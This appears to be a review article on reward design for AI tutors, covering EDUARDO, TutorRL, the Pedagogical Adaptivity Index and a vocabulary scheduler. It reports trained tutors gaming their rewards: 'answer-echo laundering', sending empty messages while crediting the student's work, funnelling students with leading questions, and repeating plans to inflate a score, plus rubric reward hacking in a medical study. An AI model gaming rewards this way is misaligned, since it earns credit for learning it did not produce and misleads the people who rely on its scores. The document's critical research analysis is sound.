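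### Writing the variants

The problems came from the same BigMath collection that TutorRL used. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one with different numbers or a different story but kept the solution steps the same. For example, "What is the sum of the prime factors of 85,085?" (answer 53) became the same question about 34,034 (answer 50).

Each variant then had to pass two checks:

- Gemini solved the variant in a fresh conversation, without seeing the answer it had intended. The researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched.
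- The simulated student tried the original and the variant 16 times each. The researchers rejected a variant if the student solved it more than 75% of the time, or if the two success rates differed by more than 37.5 percentage points.

Gemini produced an acceptable variant for 98.8% of the problems. The researchers then removed any pair containing a problem that the student never solved or solved more than 90% of the time, leaving 8,671 pairs. In the training pairs, the student solved the originals 28.9% of the time and the variants 28.0%.

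Individual pairs can match much less closely. For example, the student might solve an original in 4 of 16 attempts and its variant in 10. The mismatch probably does little harm, because the reward compares the student's scores on the same variant before and after the conversation. The earlier score is fixed before the conversation starts, so a tutor can't increase the gain by making the student look weak at first.

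Solving the variants blind is a good check on the answers, but it doesn't show how much new work a variant requires. In the example above, 85,085 is 5 × 17,017 and 34,034 is 2 × 17,017. A student who has already written down that 17,017 is 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 has done most of the work for the variant.

### Hiding the tutor's words

When the conversation ends, the program replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The student then tries the variant 16 times with only this record to draw on. Macina and colleagues compare this to taking away the teacher's notes before an exam. They cite research finding that people learn more from what they produce themselves than from what they passively read.

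Hiding the tutor's words affects a simulated student more than it would affect a child, who may remember a good explanation without writing anything down. A fixed language model loses whatever the program removes from its context, so the reward probably undervalues explaining.

EDUARDO's reward also has a loophole, which tutors found during development. A tutor could state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, and the student's reply would still be available during the test. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". Repeating the final answer helps little when the test is a variant, but a tutor could help the student much more by dictating a method, such as "divide by 5, then by 7, then by 11", and having the student write it out.

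Some tutors also learned to send messages with no content while the student kept working. The student's attempts stayed in the record and helped it with the variant, so the tutor earned a reward for progress it had not contributed to. To watch for both behaviors, the researchers read conversations and had a separate model judge how much of the work the student had done independently.

### Two pass-or-fail gates

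The recipe also has two gates, one for solution handover and one for correctness. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the conversation and votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. If the tutor fails either gate, its reward is −0.2, however well the student did.

A tutor fails the handover gate in any of these cases:

- It states the final answer before the student has reached it.
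- It names the key method before the student has tried anything.
- It lays out the whole solution and leaves the student only the arithmetic.

Rephrasing a hint as a question doesn't help if the question gives away the key step, as in "What do you get when you factor out *x*?" This rule should catch some of the question-based drilling that TutorRL's judge was likely to miss.

The correctness gate rejects tutors that make false statements, "correct" steps that were right, or leave student errors unaddressed by the end. It also rejects tutors that ask the student to repeat what they were just told or that never engage with the problem. These last two rules seem aimed at echoing and idling.

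The gates still allow drill. Once the student has made an attempt, the tutor may name the method and demonstrate it on a different example. A tutor could let the student fail once, name the method and then ask for one step at a time.

Macina and colleagues argue that EDUARDO, unlike TutorRL, doesn't need a carefully balanced penalty, because giving the student the answer no longer raises the gain. They used the same penalty for all four sizes of tutor.

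### Calculating one reward

Suppose the student solves a variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 8 of 16 after it. The learning gain is

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

The tutor receives 0.33 if it passes both gates and keeps its messages short. If the student does worse after the conversation, the reward is the change in performance, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.125 gives −0.125.

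Messages longer than 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) reduce a positive reward. A conversation made up entirely of 300-token messages loses half of it. The formula gives longer messages more weight, so a tutor can't avoid most of the penalty for a lecture by adding short remarks. A single 600-token lecture would keep only 10% of the reward. Adding nine 10-token remarks would raise this to 22%, compared with 91% if the formula took a simple average over messages. A similar limit applies to the tutor's private reasoning.

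A single reward is a very rough measure. If the student's true success rate after the conversation is 50%, the standard error with 16 answers is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, or about 0.17 after dividing by 0.75 to match the gain formula. The same lesson could easily earn 0.17 if the student got 6 answers right, or 0.50 if it got 10 right. The score from before the conversation is uncertain too, which raises the standard error to about 0.19. But all 16 conversations about a problem share that score, so its error mostly cancels out when training compares them.

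A typical training run has 100 steps of 256 conversations each, so most of this luck averages out. More conversations wouldn't correct a bias in the test, such as a variant that the student can solve with a memorised routine.

### Gains on tutored and unseen problems

Macina and colleagues tested their tutors and several others on 494 problems they had not used in training. They measured the student's gain on both the tutored problem and its variant, with the tutor's words hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the tutor had given the student the solution.

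| Tutor | Gain on tutored problem | Gain on variant | Conversations with handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (TutorRL before training) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 93% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (EDUARDO-27B before training) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 9% |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 9% |
| EDUARDO-14B | 0.43 | 0.21 | 32% |
| EDUARDO-9B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 25% |
| EDUARDO-4B | 0.37 | 0.25 | 31% |
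| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.21 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 7% |

With every tutor, the student gained less on the variant than on the tutored problem, often only about half as much. The two Gemini models show the same gap without having been trained on either reward, so the gap alone isn't a sign of teaching to the test. The student's notes are about the tutored problem and may well include its answer.

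A better sign would be training that raised the rewarded score more than the other. TutorRL was rewarded for success on the tutored problem, and training raised its gain there from 0.18 to 0.22, while its gain on variants went from 0.14 to 0.13. EDUARDO-27B was rewarded for success on variants, and training raised its gain from 0.22 to 0.29 on variants and from 0.44 to 0.46 on the tutored problem. Both tutors improved mainly on the type of problem they were rewarded for.

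But TutorRL's changes are no larger than the margin of error, about 0.04 for each figure. EDUARDO-14B also doesn't fit the pattern, because it was rewarded for success on variants but its gain rose much more on the tutored problem (from 0.20 to 0.43) than on variants (from 0.19 to 0.21). That comparison is unreliable too, since the untrained 14B model ran out of space in a quarter of its conversations, which probably lowered its scores.

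The gains on variants are surprisingly similar given how differently the tutors behave. Students gained 0.13 with TutorRL, which gave away most solutions, and only 0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely did. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and that the simulated gain is a weak way to rank tutors. The comparison didn't include a tutor that only wrote "go on", which would have shown how much students gain without help.

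### A second measurement of TutorRL's handovers

The new estimates of how often TutorRL gives away the answer are far higher than the original ones. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors with Gemma 3 as the judge, the untrained model gave away the answer in 29.3% of conversations and the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 did so in 10.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the rates were 93% before training and 83% after.

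The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the judges and conversations were different and Gemini probably applied stricter rules. The relative changes are more informative. In Gemma's ratings, every version with λ of 0.75 or more gave away solutions at least a third less often than the untrained model, but in Gemini's, the released version did so only about a tenth less often. TutorRL may have learned to avoid the giveaways its own judge could detect while still making others, such as naming the method too early.

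A more innocent explanation is that the released model, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, may have been trained with λ = 0.5. Its public description doesn't give the λ used, but Gemma's results at that setting showed only a modest fall, from 29.3% to 25.1%, so the two measurements would roughly agree.

### Training without the variants

Macina and colleagues tested each part of the recipe by training the 4B model once with the full recipe and once without each part in turn. The teaching score in the table comes from a separate model, and the last column shows how often that model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's.

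| Training | Gain on variant (95% interval) | Gain on tutored problem | Handover | Teaching score | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 0.37 | 31% | 7.92 | 78% |
| Post-test on the tutored problem | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | 0.40 | 47% | 5.25 | 56% |
| No gates | 0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | 0.38 | 61% | 6.10 | 65% |
| Tutor's words not hidden | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | 0.39 | 13% | 6.48 | 65% |

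If the narrow reward had led to narrow teaching, the student should have done better on tutored problems and worse on variants when the post-test repeated the tutored problem. Both differences are in that direction but tiny. The student gained 0.03 more on the tutored problem and 0.02 less on variants, and the intervals overlap almost completely. If we treat the two results as independent, the narrow reward could plausibly have reduced the gain on variants by as much as 0.08, about a third, or increased it slightly. The experiment shows no sign of a large loss in near transfer, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

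One possible reason is that the rest of the recipe had already removed the easiest shortcuts. The tutor's words are hidden and handovers are penalised, so the tutor has to get the student to write down useful reasoning, even when the post-test repeats the tutored problem. That reasoning will usually work on a close copy too. This gives some support to the hope that a narrow reward can produce broader teaching.

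Another possibility is that the student's score hardly depends on how it was taught. The tutor trained without gates handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student still gained about as much as the other tutors' students. Macina and colleagues think the student reaches a ceiling of about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it. The ceiling can't be absolute, since EDUARDO-27B reached 0.29, but a test that can barely distinguish between tutors is also poor at detecting narrow teaching.

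This helps explain why the gates were necessary. The tutor kept giving answers away even though doing so no longer raised its reward, because it didn't lower the reward either.

The rise in handovers from 31% to 47% is clearer than the change in gains, since the intervals for the two handover rates don't overlap. The gates were still active in that training run, so the tutor must often have handed over solutions in ways that the training judge missed or did not penalise enough to prevent. The tutor also had more reason to hand over solutions, because an answer that the student copies into its notes helps a lot if the post-test repeats the problem, but hardly at all if the numbers change. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the result.

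### What the teaching score measures

The teaching score comes from Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*. They trained a small language model on pairs of tutor replies to score guiding questions and hints above replies that gave away part of the solution. In a test on 482 pairs, it scored the expert teacher's reply above the novice's 84% of the time.

For the EDUARDO comparison, each tutor wrote the next reply at the midpoint of each of 500 MathDial conversations between human teachers and simulated students. The model scored the tutor's reply above the human teacher's 78% of the time with the full recipe and 56% of the time when the post-test repeated the tutored problem. These percentages are easier to compare than the scores, which have no natural unit.

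This is a useful check because EDUARDO wasn't trained on the score. But the two projects share authors and ideas, and the scoring model, like the gates, favours withholding answers. The scoring model's training data also included MathDial conversations. On recordings from another source, Eedi, the full recipe had a smaller advantage. The scoring model rated its replies above the human teacher's 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the tutor trained without variants. The tutor trained without gates did slightly better than either, at 74%.

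The evidence therefore suggests that variants improve the tutor's style, at least according to a model that rates questions highly, but it doesn't show that they improve what students can do. The paper's summary could easily give the opposite impression, because it credits the variants with better "out-of-domain transfer". The phrase refers to the tutor's performance on other benchmarks, with other students and judges, not to students applying what they had learned to other kinds of problem.

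All these comparisons rest on one training run for each version, at one model size. The intervals reflect the choice of test problems, but not how much the tutor might vary between training runs with different random seeds. Even the fall in the teaching score from 7.92 to 5.25 could partly be luck. Macina and colleagues accept this, and describe the experiment as identifying which behaviour each part affects rather than establishing that each part is necessary.

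The version that could see the tutor's words is especially hard to interpret. More than a quarter of its messages reached the student empty because the tutor had used up its allowance on private reasoning, and 40% of its conversations were cut short. Its handover rate was only 13%, perhaps because an empty message can't give anything away.

### What a near copy lets through

One pair in the test set shows what this kind of post-test can miss. The tutored problem is to find *m*² − 2*m* + 1, where *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0. Since *m* is a root, *m*² − 2*m* = 7, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8.

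In the variant, *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0 and the task is to find *r*² − 5*r* + 10. The same trick works, since replacing *r*² − 5*r* with 4 gives 14.

A student can also get both answers without any algebra, by dropping the minus sign from the last number in the equation and adding the last number in the question. This gives 7 + 1 and 4 + 10. If it passed the gates, a tutor that taught this rule could earn as much reward as one that explained what a root is.

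Now go back to the first equation and ask for *m*³ − 11*m*. The expression *m*² − 2*m* doesn't appear, so there is nothing to replace with 7. The student has to rewrite the equation as *m*² = 2*m* + 7 and multiply both sides by *m*:

*m*³ = 2*m*² + 7*m* = 2(2*m* + 7) + 7*m* = 11*m* + 14.

So *m*³ − 11*m* is 14. (The variant has the same answer by coincidence.) An easier question, 3*m*² − 6*m* + 1, falls between the two. The student can still use the trick, but only after noticing that the first two terms are three times *m*² − 2*m*.

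| Question | Adding the last numbers | Replacing a matching expression | Understanding the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*² − 2*m* + 1 | 8 (right) | 8 (right) | 8 (right) |
| *r*² − 5*r* + 10 | 14 (right) | 14 (right) | 14 (right) |
| 3*m*² − 6*m* + 1 | 8 (wrong) | no exact match | 22 (right) |
| *m*³ − 11*m* | no number to add | no match | 14 (right) |

The variant rules out a student who has only memorised the answer 8. It doesn't distinguish between the three approaches in the table, so EDUARDO's reward for this pair doesn't either.

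Questions with a different structure aren't a perfect test of understanding. A student who knows the quadratic formula could find that *m* is 1 + 2√2 or 1 − 2√2, cube it and reach 14 by brute force. A good set of far-transfer questions would also have to make such workarounds difficult.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025), a benchmark of language models' own mathematical reasoning, shows one way to do this. It has a simple and a hard set of altered problems. For the simple set, annotators mostly changed numbers and checked that the same reasoning still worked. For the hard set, they made changes such as removing a symmetry that the original solution relied on, or making a number too large for brute force to be practical.

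The changes in the hard set were specific to each problem, so writing thousands of them for training would take a lot of work. A developer could start with a few hundred and use them only to test finished tutors. If the tutor trained on variants and the one trained on the tutored problem did equally well on these too, that would be much better evidence that the narrow reward was harmless. Macina and colleagues measured only near transfer, which they list as a limitation.

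### More questions, less telling

The reward also changed how the tutor taught. Macina and colleagues measured this with TutorMoments, a benchmark built from transcripts of real mathematics tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7. Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe in *When Help is Unhelpful* how experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and asking the student to think harder. At each of these moments, a language model takes over as tutor and writes three messages, while another model plays the student. Zhang and colleagues also sorted tutors' moves into 13 categories.

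Macina and colleagues tested the 27B model at 100 of these moments before and after training:

| Type of move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

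The EDUARDO paper regards the increase in requests for justification as a discovery, because the reward has no term for them. This is plausible, since a student who is asked why an answer is right writes down reasoning that it can still read during the test. But other parts of the recipe also encourage these requests. The gates penalise telling, the length limit discourages lectures, and the tutor's training instructions said that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words.

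The rise in guiding questions is worrying because Zhang and colleagues define these as leading questions that "funnel the student toward a specific answer" without asking for a justification. Macina and colleagues give an example in which each term of a sequence is three times the one before, and the student has to find the number after 2 and 6. The trained tutor asks for the second term, then what the problem says to do to get from one term to the next, and then what to do with 6. The student does the calculations and correctly answers 18, but the tutor has chosen every step.

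A tutor can use leading questions to drill an item-specific procedure without ever stating it. For a simple sequence, a few leading questions may be all a struggling student needs. But they now make up about two-fifths of the tutor's moves, compared with about a tenth of the human tutors' moves that Zhang and colleagues analysed, though they used a different model to classify the moves.

The trained tutor also asked for more demanding thinking in 44% of the moments when teachers had judged the student ready for it, up from 31%. Such scores depend heavily on the set-up, so it is safer to compare them within one test than across tests. With a similarly plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48% in this test but only 21% in the original, which used a different judge, a different simulated student and more moments.

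### Why the tutor stopped asking for independent work

After training, the tutor stepped back and let the student work alone in 0.0% of its moves. Good teachers usually withdraw help gradually as a student improves, a practice known as support fading. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of fading appear over several problems, whereas each EDUARDO conversation covers only one.

The reward helps explain this, because stepping back can lower the tutor's reward in training and has little or no benefit. The student's notes are just as useful in the post-test whether it wrote them alone or in reply to leading questions. But a student working alone is more likely to make mistakes, which stay in its notes and may cause the tutor to fail the correctness gate if it doesn't address them. The simulated student also can't forget its notes or become too dependent on help over several weeks,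 so the tutor is never penalized for helping too much.

Teachers produce a similar effect when they drop topics that never appear on the test. The handover gate can't prevent this, because it only penalises the tutor for giving too much away at certain points and doesn't require it to give less help as the student improves.

The tutor never stepped back in this test, but it wrote only about 300 messages, so it might still do so about 1% of the time. Language models rarely stepped back in the first place. *TutorMoments* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's introduction to the benchmark, reports that human tutors are much more likely than models to let students work independently, even when the models' instructions explain when to help and when to hold back.

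A developer could reward independent work by giving the student several problems in a row, gradually reducing the help allowed on the later ones, and basing the tutor's reward only on those. The tutor would then lose reward if its student could solve a problem only by answering a series of leading questions.

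## The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index: training on a score for good teaching

A developer could score the teaching itself instead of improving the student's test. A list of good teaching practices looks harder to game than a single question, and using it doesn't require a simulated student. Researchers already evaluate AI tutors this way. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked two AI tutors' feedback on programming exercises against eight criteria, such as whether the tutor found the mistake and withheld the answer.

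In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) trained a tutor to do well on a score of this kind. The score rose sharply, but educators thought the teaching had become much worse.

### Twenty-five separate decisions

Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index measures how well a lesson plan suits a particular learner. The tutor reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions, with four options for each:

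| Decision | Example of an option | What the index compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the content | Structured explanation | The learner's goal and existing knowledge |
| Type of task | Iterative practice | The learner's stage and goal |
| Support | Directive guidance | The study setting and existing knowledge |
| Engagement | Collaborative work | The study setting, goal and stage |
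| Approach to the subject | Procedural | The subject and the learner's stage |

The researchers used theories of learning to score every option between −1 and 1 for each kind of learner, and fixed these scores before rating any plans. A decision's score is the average of the two or three values that apply to it, and the index is the average of all 25 decision scores. The tutor also writes a short description of each choice, but these descriptions don't affect the index.

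Take a learner who is building a skill and whose goal is to remember or understand the material. The four types of task score as follows:

| Type of task | Score for the learner's stage | Score for the goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation building (forming a first idea of the topic) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Iterative practice | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Contextual bridging (roughly, using the idea in a new setting) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
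| Connective synthesis (roughly, linking several ideas) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

A sensible plan might begin with representation building, continue with three rounds of practice and end by using the skill in a new setting. That plan scores (0.25 + 3 × 0.75 − 0.50) / 5 = 0.40 on this decision, while a plan of five rounds of practice scores 0.75.

### Why repetition gets the top score

The average of five scores can't be higher than the best single score, and a plan that repeats the highest-scoring choice five times reaches that limit. This is true for any values the researchers put in their tables, including more accurate ones. The index has no term for how one activity relates to the next. It also treats the learner's situation as fixed, so a learner who is building a skill in the first activity is treated as being at the same stage in the fifth, however well the lesson has gone.

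A plan can include some variety and still score high. If the plan replaced one round of practice with representation building, it would still score 0.65. But training to maximize the index would still favor plans that score higher.

Repetition isn't always the only way to get the top score. For a learner who is developing competency and whose goal is to evaluate or create, contextual bridging and connective synthesis both score 0.75, so a plan that alternated between them would do as well as one that repeated either. There are several ties like this in Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's tables, although they write that each decision has one best option in each case.

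Their claim that other scores for AI tutors, including TutorRL's, have the same flaw goes too far. The argument requires that separate scores are averaged and that the situation stays the same. TutorRL's judge assessed whole conversations. The pass-or-fail gates that Macina and colleagues use in EDUARDO also apply to whole conversations, and they are not averaged into the score. Niousha and colleagues applied their criteria to one message at a time, but one criterion is whether the tutor has found a genuine mistake in the student's latest work. The same message would no longer meet that criterion once the student had corrected the mistake.

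### What happened when a tutor trained on the index

The researchers first gave 2,000 invented learner descriptions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose plans had an average index of 0.29. They chose the 30 lowest-scoring plans to improve and the eight highest-scoring to leave unchanged as controls.

Google doesn't release Gemini's parameters, so the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, instead. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples covered 589 of the learners, including the 30 with the weakest plans. In each example, a program chose the highest-scoring option for every decision and repeated those choices in all five activities.

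Thirty-one educators then rated the plans from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the learner. All had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme in AI and education. In the first round they rated Gemini's plans. Several weeks later they rated plans for the same learners, but the trained model had written new ones for the 30 weak cases. The educators didn't know about the index or which plans had changed.

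| Plans | Index | Educators' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 30 weak cases, Gemini's plans | 0.05 | 4.46 |
| 30 weak cases, trained model's plans | 0.42 | 3.03 |
| 8 controls, first round | 0.59 | 4.39 |
| 8 controls, second round (same plans) | 0.59 | 4.51 |

The controls' ratings barely changed, so the educators hadn't become stricter. The change of model is harder to rule out as an explanation. Before training, Qwen scored 0.06 on the 30 weak cases and repeated its choices about as often as Gemini, which suggests that the two models planned similarly. But no educator rated the untrained Qwen's plans, so they might not have received 4.46 too.

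The first round also weakens the study's main conclusion that a valid measure of teaching can still be a bad training target. The principle is sound, but the educators rated the plans with the lowest and highest index scores almost the same. About 90% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little room for differences to appear. The study therefore did not establish that the index measured what educators regard as good teaching, even before anyone trained on it.

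### The same task for 200 learners

The trained model repeated its choices in every plan it wrote, including plans for 200 learners it had never seen. It also gave all 200 learners the same type of task, iterative practice. The untrained Qwen had used all four types, varying the main one from learner to learner.

This is a different failure from repetition within a plan, because the index doesn't give practice a high score for every learner. For a learner who is close to mastery and whose goal is to evaluate or create, practice scores −0.5 and connective synthesis scores 1. The average score for task type fell accordingly, from 0.24 to 0.04. Random choices would have averaged about 0.14 across the original 2,000 learners.

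The index as a whole still rose, from 0.30 to 0.42. For that to happen, the other four decisions must have improved by about 0.20 each on average:

(4 × 0.20 − 0.20) / 5 = 0.12.

The score was designed to measure whether a tutor adapts to its learners, but it went up while the tutor stopped adapting one of its five decisions.

The learner descriptions were probably part of the cause. The tutor has to know the learner's stage to judge when practice is suitable, and the descriptions gave little indication of it. Gemini identified the stage correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one, and Qwen did no better than 32%. The training examples also came from cases where Gemini's plans were weakest, especially beginners building a skill, so practice may have been the right answer unusually often. Better descriptions and a broader set of examples might have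 prevented this failure, but not the repetition within each plan.

### How much did repetition lower the ratings?

The educators also wrote down the weakest aspect of each plan. Two people coded a sample of these comments and found complaints about monotony in 19% to 25% of comments on the trained model's plans, but in at most 3% of comments on Gemini's original plans. Educators who complained of monotony gave an average rating of 2.2.

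Those who didn't mention the repetition still gave only 3.2, far below the original 4.46. Some may have disliked it without saying so, but the descriptions in the plans were also obviously generic. The example answers had taken their descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases that never mentioned the learner, and the trained model copied these phrases word for word in 748 of its 750 descriptions. Only 3% of the words in its descriptions also appeared in the account of the learner, compared with 21% in Gemini's plans.

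Any teacher would probably mark down a plan that ignores the learner it is meant for. The study can't separate this effect from that of the repeated choices, so the 1.4-point fall doesn't measure the harm done by repetition. The researchers suggest a fairer experiment, in which the trained model would describe each choice in its own words.

They tried to repair the index by having the learner move up a stage every two activities during the plan. Under the revised scoring, pure repetition is the best plan for only 45 of the 432 possible kinds of learner. The trained model's lead over Gemini shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the revised scores matched the educators' ratings no better than the original scores did. Nobody trained a tutor on the revised index, so its effect on teaching is unknown.

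The researchers also trained four models on examples in which only one of Gemini's five decisions had been corrected. The best of these models reached an index of 0.25, compared with about 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.40 for the model trained on fully corrected examples. They conclude that a high index requires repetition. This doesn't follow, because correcting one decision out of five would probably produce a smaller gain even if repetition weren't necessary.

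### Copying a bad plan and discovering one

The tutor in this study learned to repeat itself by imitating repetitive examples, not by discovering that repetition was rewarded. A tutor trained with reinforcement learning would start from its own varied plans. It would have the same incentive to repeat an option wherever that option was clearly best, but the study doesn't show how repetitive it would become or how quickly.

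Evidence from outside education suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a similar split without any bad examples. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. A second model checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met.

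Three leading language models then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when judging by the criteria, but the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for things an answer should contain, and very little for avoiding errors or irrelevant material. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. No people judged these answers, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the tutoring study's findings as a side effect of imitation.

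A gentler use of an averaged score had better results. Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, averaged six scores for answers to questions from a beginners' programming course. They took 62 weak answers, told the models what was wrong with each and asked for another attempt. The average score rose in 51 cases, and a course instructor saw a meaningful improvement in 46.

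The models received one round of feedback, with specific advice such as adding a worked example, and their parameters didn't change. Even so, two of the six scores fell on average, including the one for introducing ideas in the right order. The evidence comes from one instructor, but it suggests a score can help find and fix weak answers even if it would be risky to train on.

### Scoring the teacher or testing the student

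The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index doesn't measure how the activities fit together, so training on it does nothing to preserve that, just as training on a narrow post-test does nothing to preserve whatever the test leaves out. Replacing the student's test with a score for teaching therefore doesn't remove the problem, even when the score has a respectable basis in theory.

One advantage of a post-test is that a fifth round of practice raises the score only if it helps the student, whereas the index gives that round full marks regardless. But blocked practice can look better than it is when the test comes straight after the lesson, so an immediate post-test might still reward the same repetitive plan. This study couldn't check that, because it had no post-test and no students, real or simulated.

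For the same reason, the lower ratings don't establish that students would learn less. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Experts who compared the AI tutors' lesson plans clearly preferred some tutors, but the researchers found no detectable difference in score gains between 12 AI tutors (p = 0.755). The study may have missed smaller differences, and it tested people right after tutoring. Still, expert opinion of a lesson plan seems to be an unreliable guide to short-term gains.

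Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend two checks for anyone who designs such a score. The first is to give the tutor pairs of learners who differ in a single respect and see whether its decisions change, which would have caught a tutor that gives everyone practice. The second is to publish what a perfect score looks like before anyone trains on it.

The second check works for post-tests too, since a developer can ask what the least useful lesson with full marks would be.

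## An online-course tutor rewarded for retention

Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, designed a reward that counts both what a learner picks up and how long the learner is likely to remember it. Neither EDUARDO's reward nor the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index accounts for retention.

AI-Tutor picks the next English word for a learner to study on MaiMemo, an Asian language-learning app with over 2 million daily users. The app shows the word, asks whether the learner knows it, and then gives the meaning and some examples. AI-Tutor isn't a language model and doesn't hold conversations.

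### How the learner forgets

AI-Tutor's learner model gives every word a half-life, *h*, which is the time it takes for the chance of recalling the word to fall to 50%. If the learner last studied the word *t* days ago, then

chance of recall = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a half-life of four days, the chance that a learner recalls a word is 50% after four days and 25% after eight. Studying the word again resets the chance to 100% and usually lengthens the half-life, so the learner forgets more slowly the next time.

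During training, a simulated student called LearnSim supplies the half-lives. Zhai and colleagues had about 23 million study records from 33,700 MaiMemo users, who received words in random order. They developed LearnSim using the records of about half of these users. It predicts whether a learner already knows a word, how long its half-life will be after they study it, and whether they will carry on with the course. The records contain learners' own reports of whether they knew a word, which is a weakness because people can misjudge their memory. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, the most confident students remembered the least a week later.

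An invented example shows how much half-lives can matter. Suppose drill raises a student's recall to 90% with a half-life of two days, while spaced practice raises it to 70% with a half-life of fourteen days.

| Time since the lesson | Drill | Spaced practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% |
| 20 hours | 67% | 67% |
| 1 day | 64% | 67% |
| 1 week | 8% | 49% |
| 4 weeks | under 1% | 18% |

The two methods are level when 0.9 × 2^(−*t*/2) = 0.7 × 2^(−*t*/14), so

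*t* = log₂(0.9/0.7) / (1/2 − 1/14) ≈ 0.85 days, or about 20 hours.

An immediate post-test would favour drill by 20 points, and a test a week later would favour spaced practice by 41. A next-day test would also correctly rank spaced practice first, but only narrowly. If drill had a half-life of ten days instead of two, it would stay ahead for almost 13 days, so a developer who doesn't know the half-lives can't know how long to wait before testing.

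AI-Tutor's learner model can't represent this trade-off, because it assumes recall is 100% after any study. The tutor controls which word the learner studies and when, but not how well the app teaches it.

### The reward for keeping knowledge

AI-Tutor receives a reward each time the learner studies a word:

reward = (1 − *p*) + β × (*h*_after − *h*_before).

Here *p* is the chance that the learner already knew the word. The first part rewards new knowledge, so an unknown word earns 1 and a word the learner had an 80% chance of knowing earns 0.2. The second part rewards retention, measured as the increase in the word's half-life. The researchers tried six values for the weight β and chose 0.1. If we measure half-life in days, a word with a half-life of four days that is reviewed four days after the last study has a *p* of 0.5. If the review lengthens the half-life to nine days, it earns 0.5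 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

The tutor is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole course, with later rewards discounted by the chance that the learner will have dropped out. If the learner has a 99.9% chance of continuing after each word, a reward 150 words later, about one day's study, keeps 86% of its value, compared with only 22% if the chance is 99%. The tutor therefore has a strong incentive not to overwhelm people with hard words.

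The part of the reward for new knowledge counts relearning but subtracts nothing for forgetting, so on this part alone, the tutor earns the most from words the student forgets quickly. If the tutor returns to words once a week, it earns 0.91 each time for a word with a two-day half-life and only 0.15 for a word with a thirty-day half-life.

The retention part of the reward counteracts this, but it can favour old words too much if the learner has an exam soon. In another invented example, the tutor can either review a word last studied ten days ago, which would lengthen its half-life from 30 days to 60, or introduce a new word with a half-life of five days.

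| Choice | Reward | Extra recall after a week | Extra recall after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the old word | 3.2 | 25 points | 30 points |
| Teach the new word | 1.5 | 38 points | almost none |

The reward favours the review, which is right for somebody who needs the words in two months but wrong for somebody with an exam next week. A reward for retention therefore still involves a choice of delay, even when no delay appears in the formula.

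### Results with simulated learners

Zhai and colleagues tested AI-Tutor on 1,000 simulated learners, who had 28 days to learn 1,000 words at 150 study turns a day. They compared it with four other ways of choosing words:

- A greedy method always picks the word that the learner is least likely to know.
- FSRS, a popular open-source scheduler, brings a word back when its estimated chance of recall falls below 50%. The researchers tested one version with a standard memory model and another with LearnSim.
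- DRL-SRS uses reinforcement learning to schedule reviews for long-term recall.

DRL-SRS did best of the four methods compared with AI-Tutor. Its learners completed the course 11.2% of the time, compared with 31.1% for AI-Tutor, and scored 22.4% on the final exam, compared with 55.9%. The greedy method had lost nearly all its learners by about day 20.

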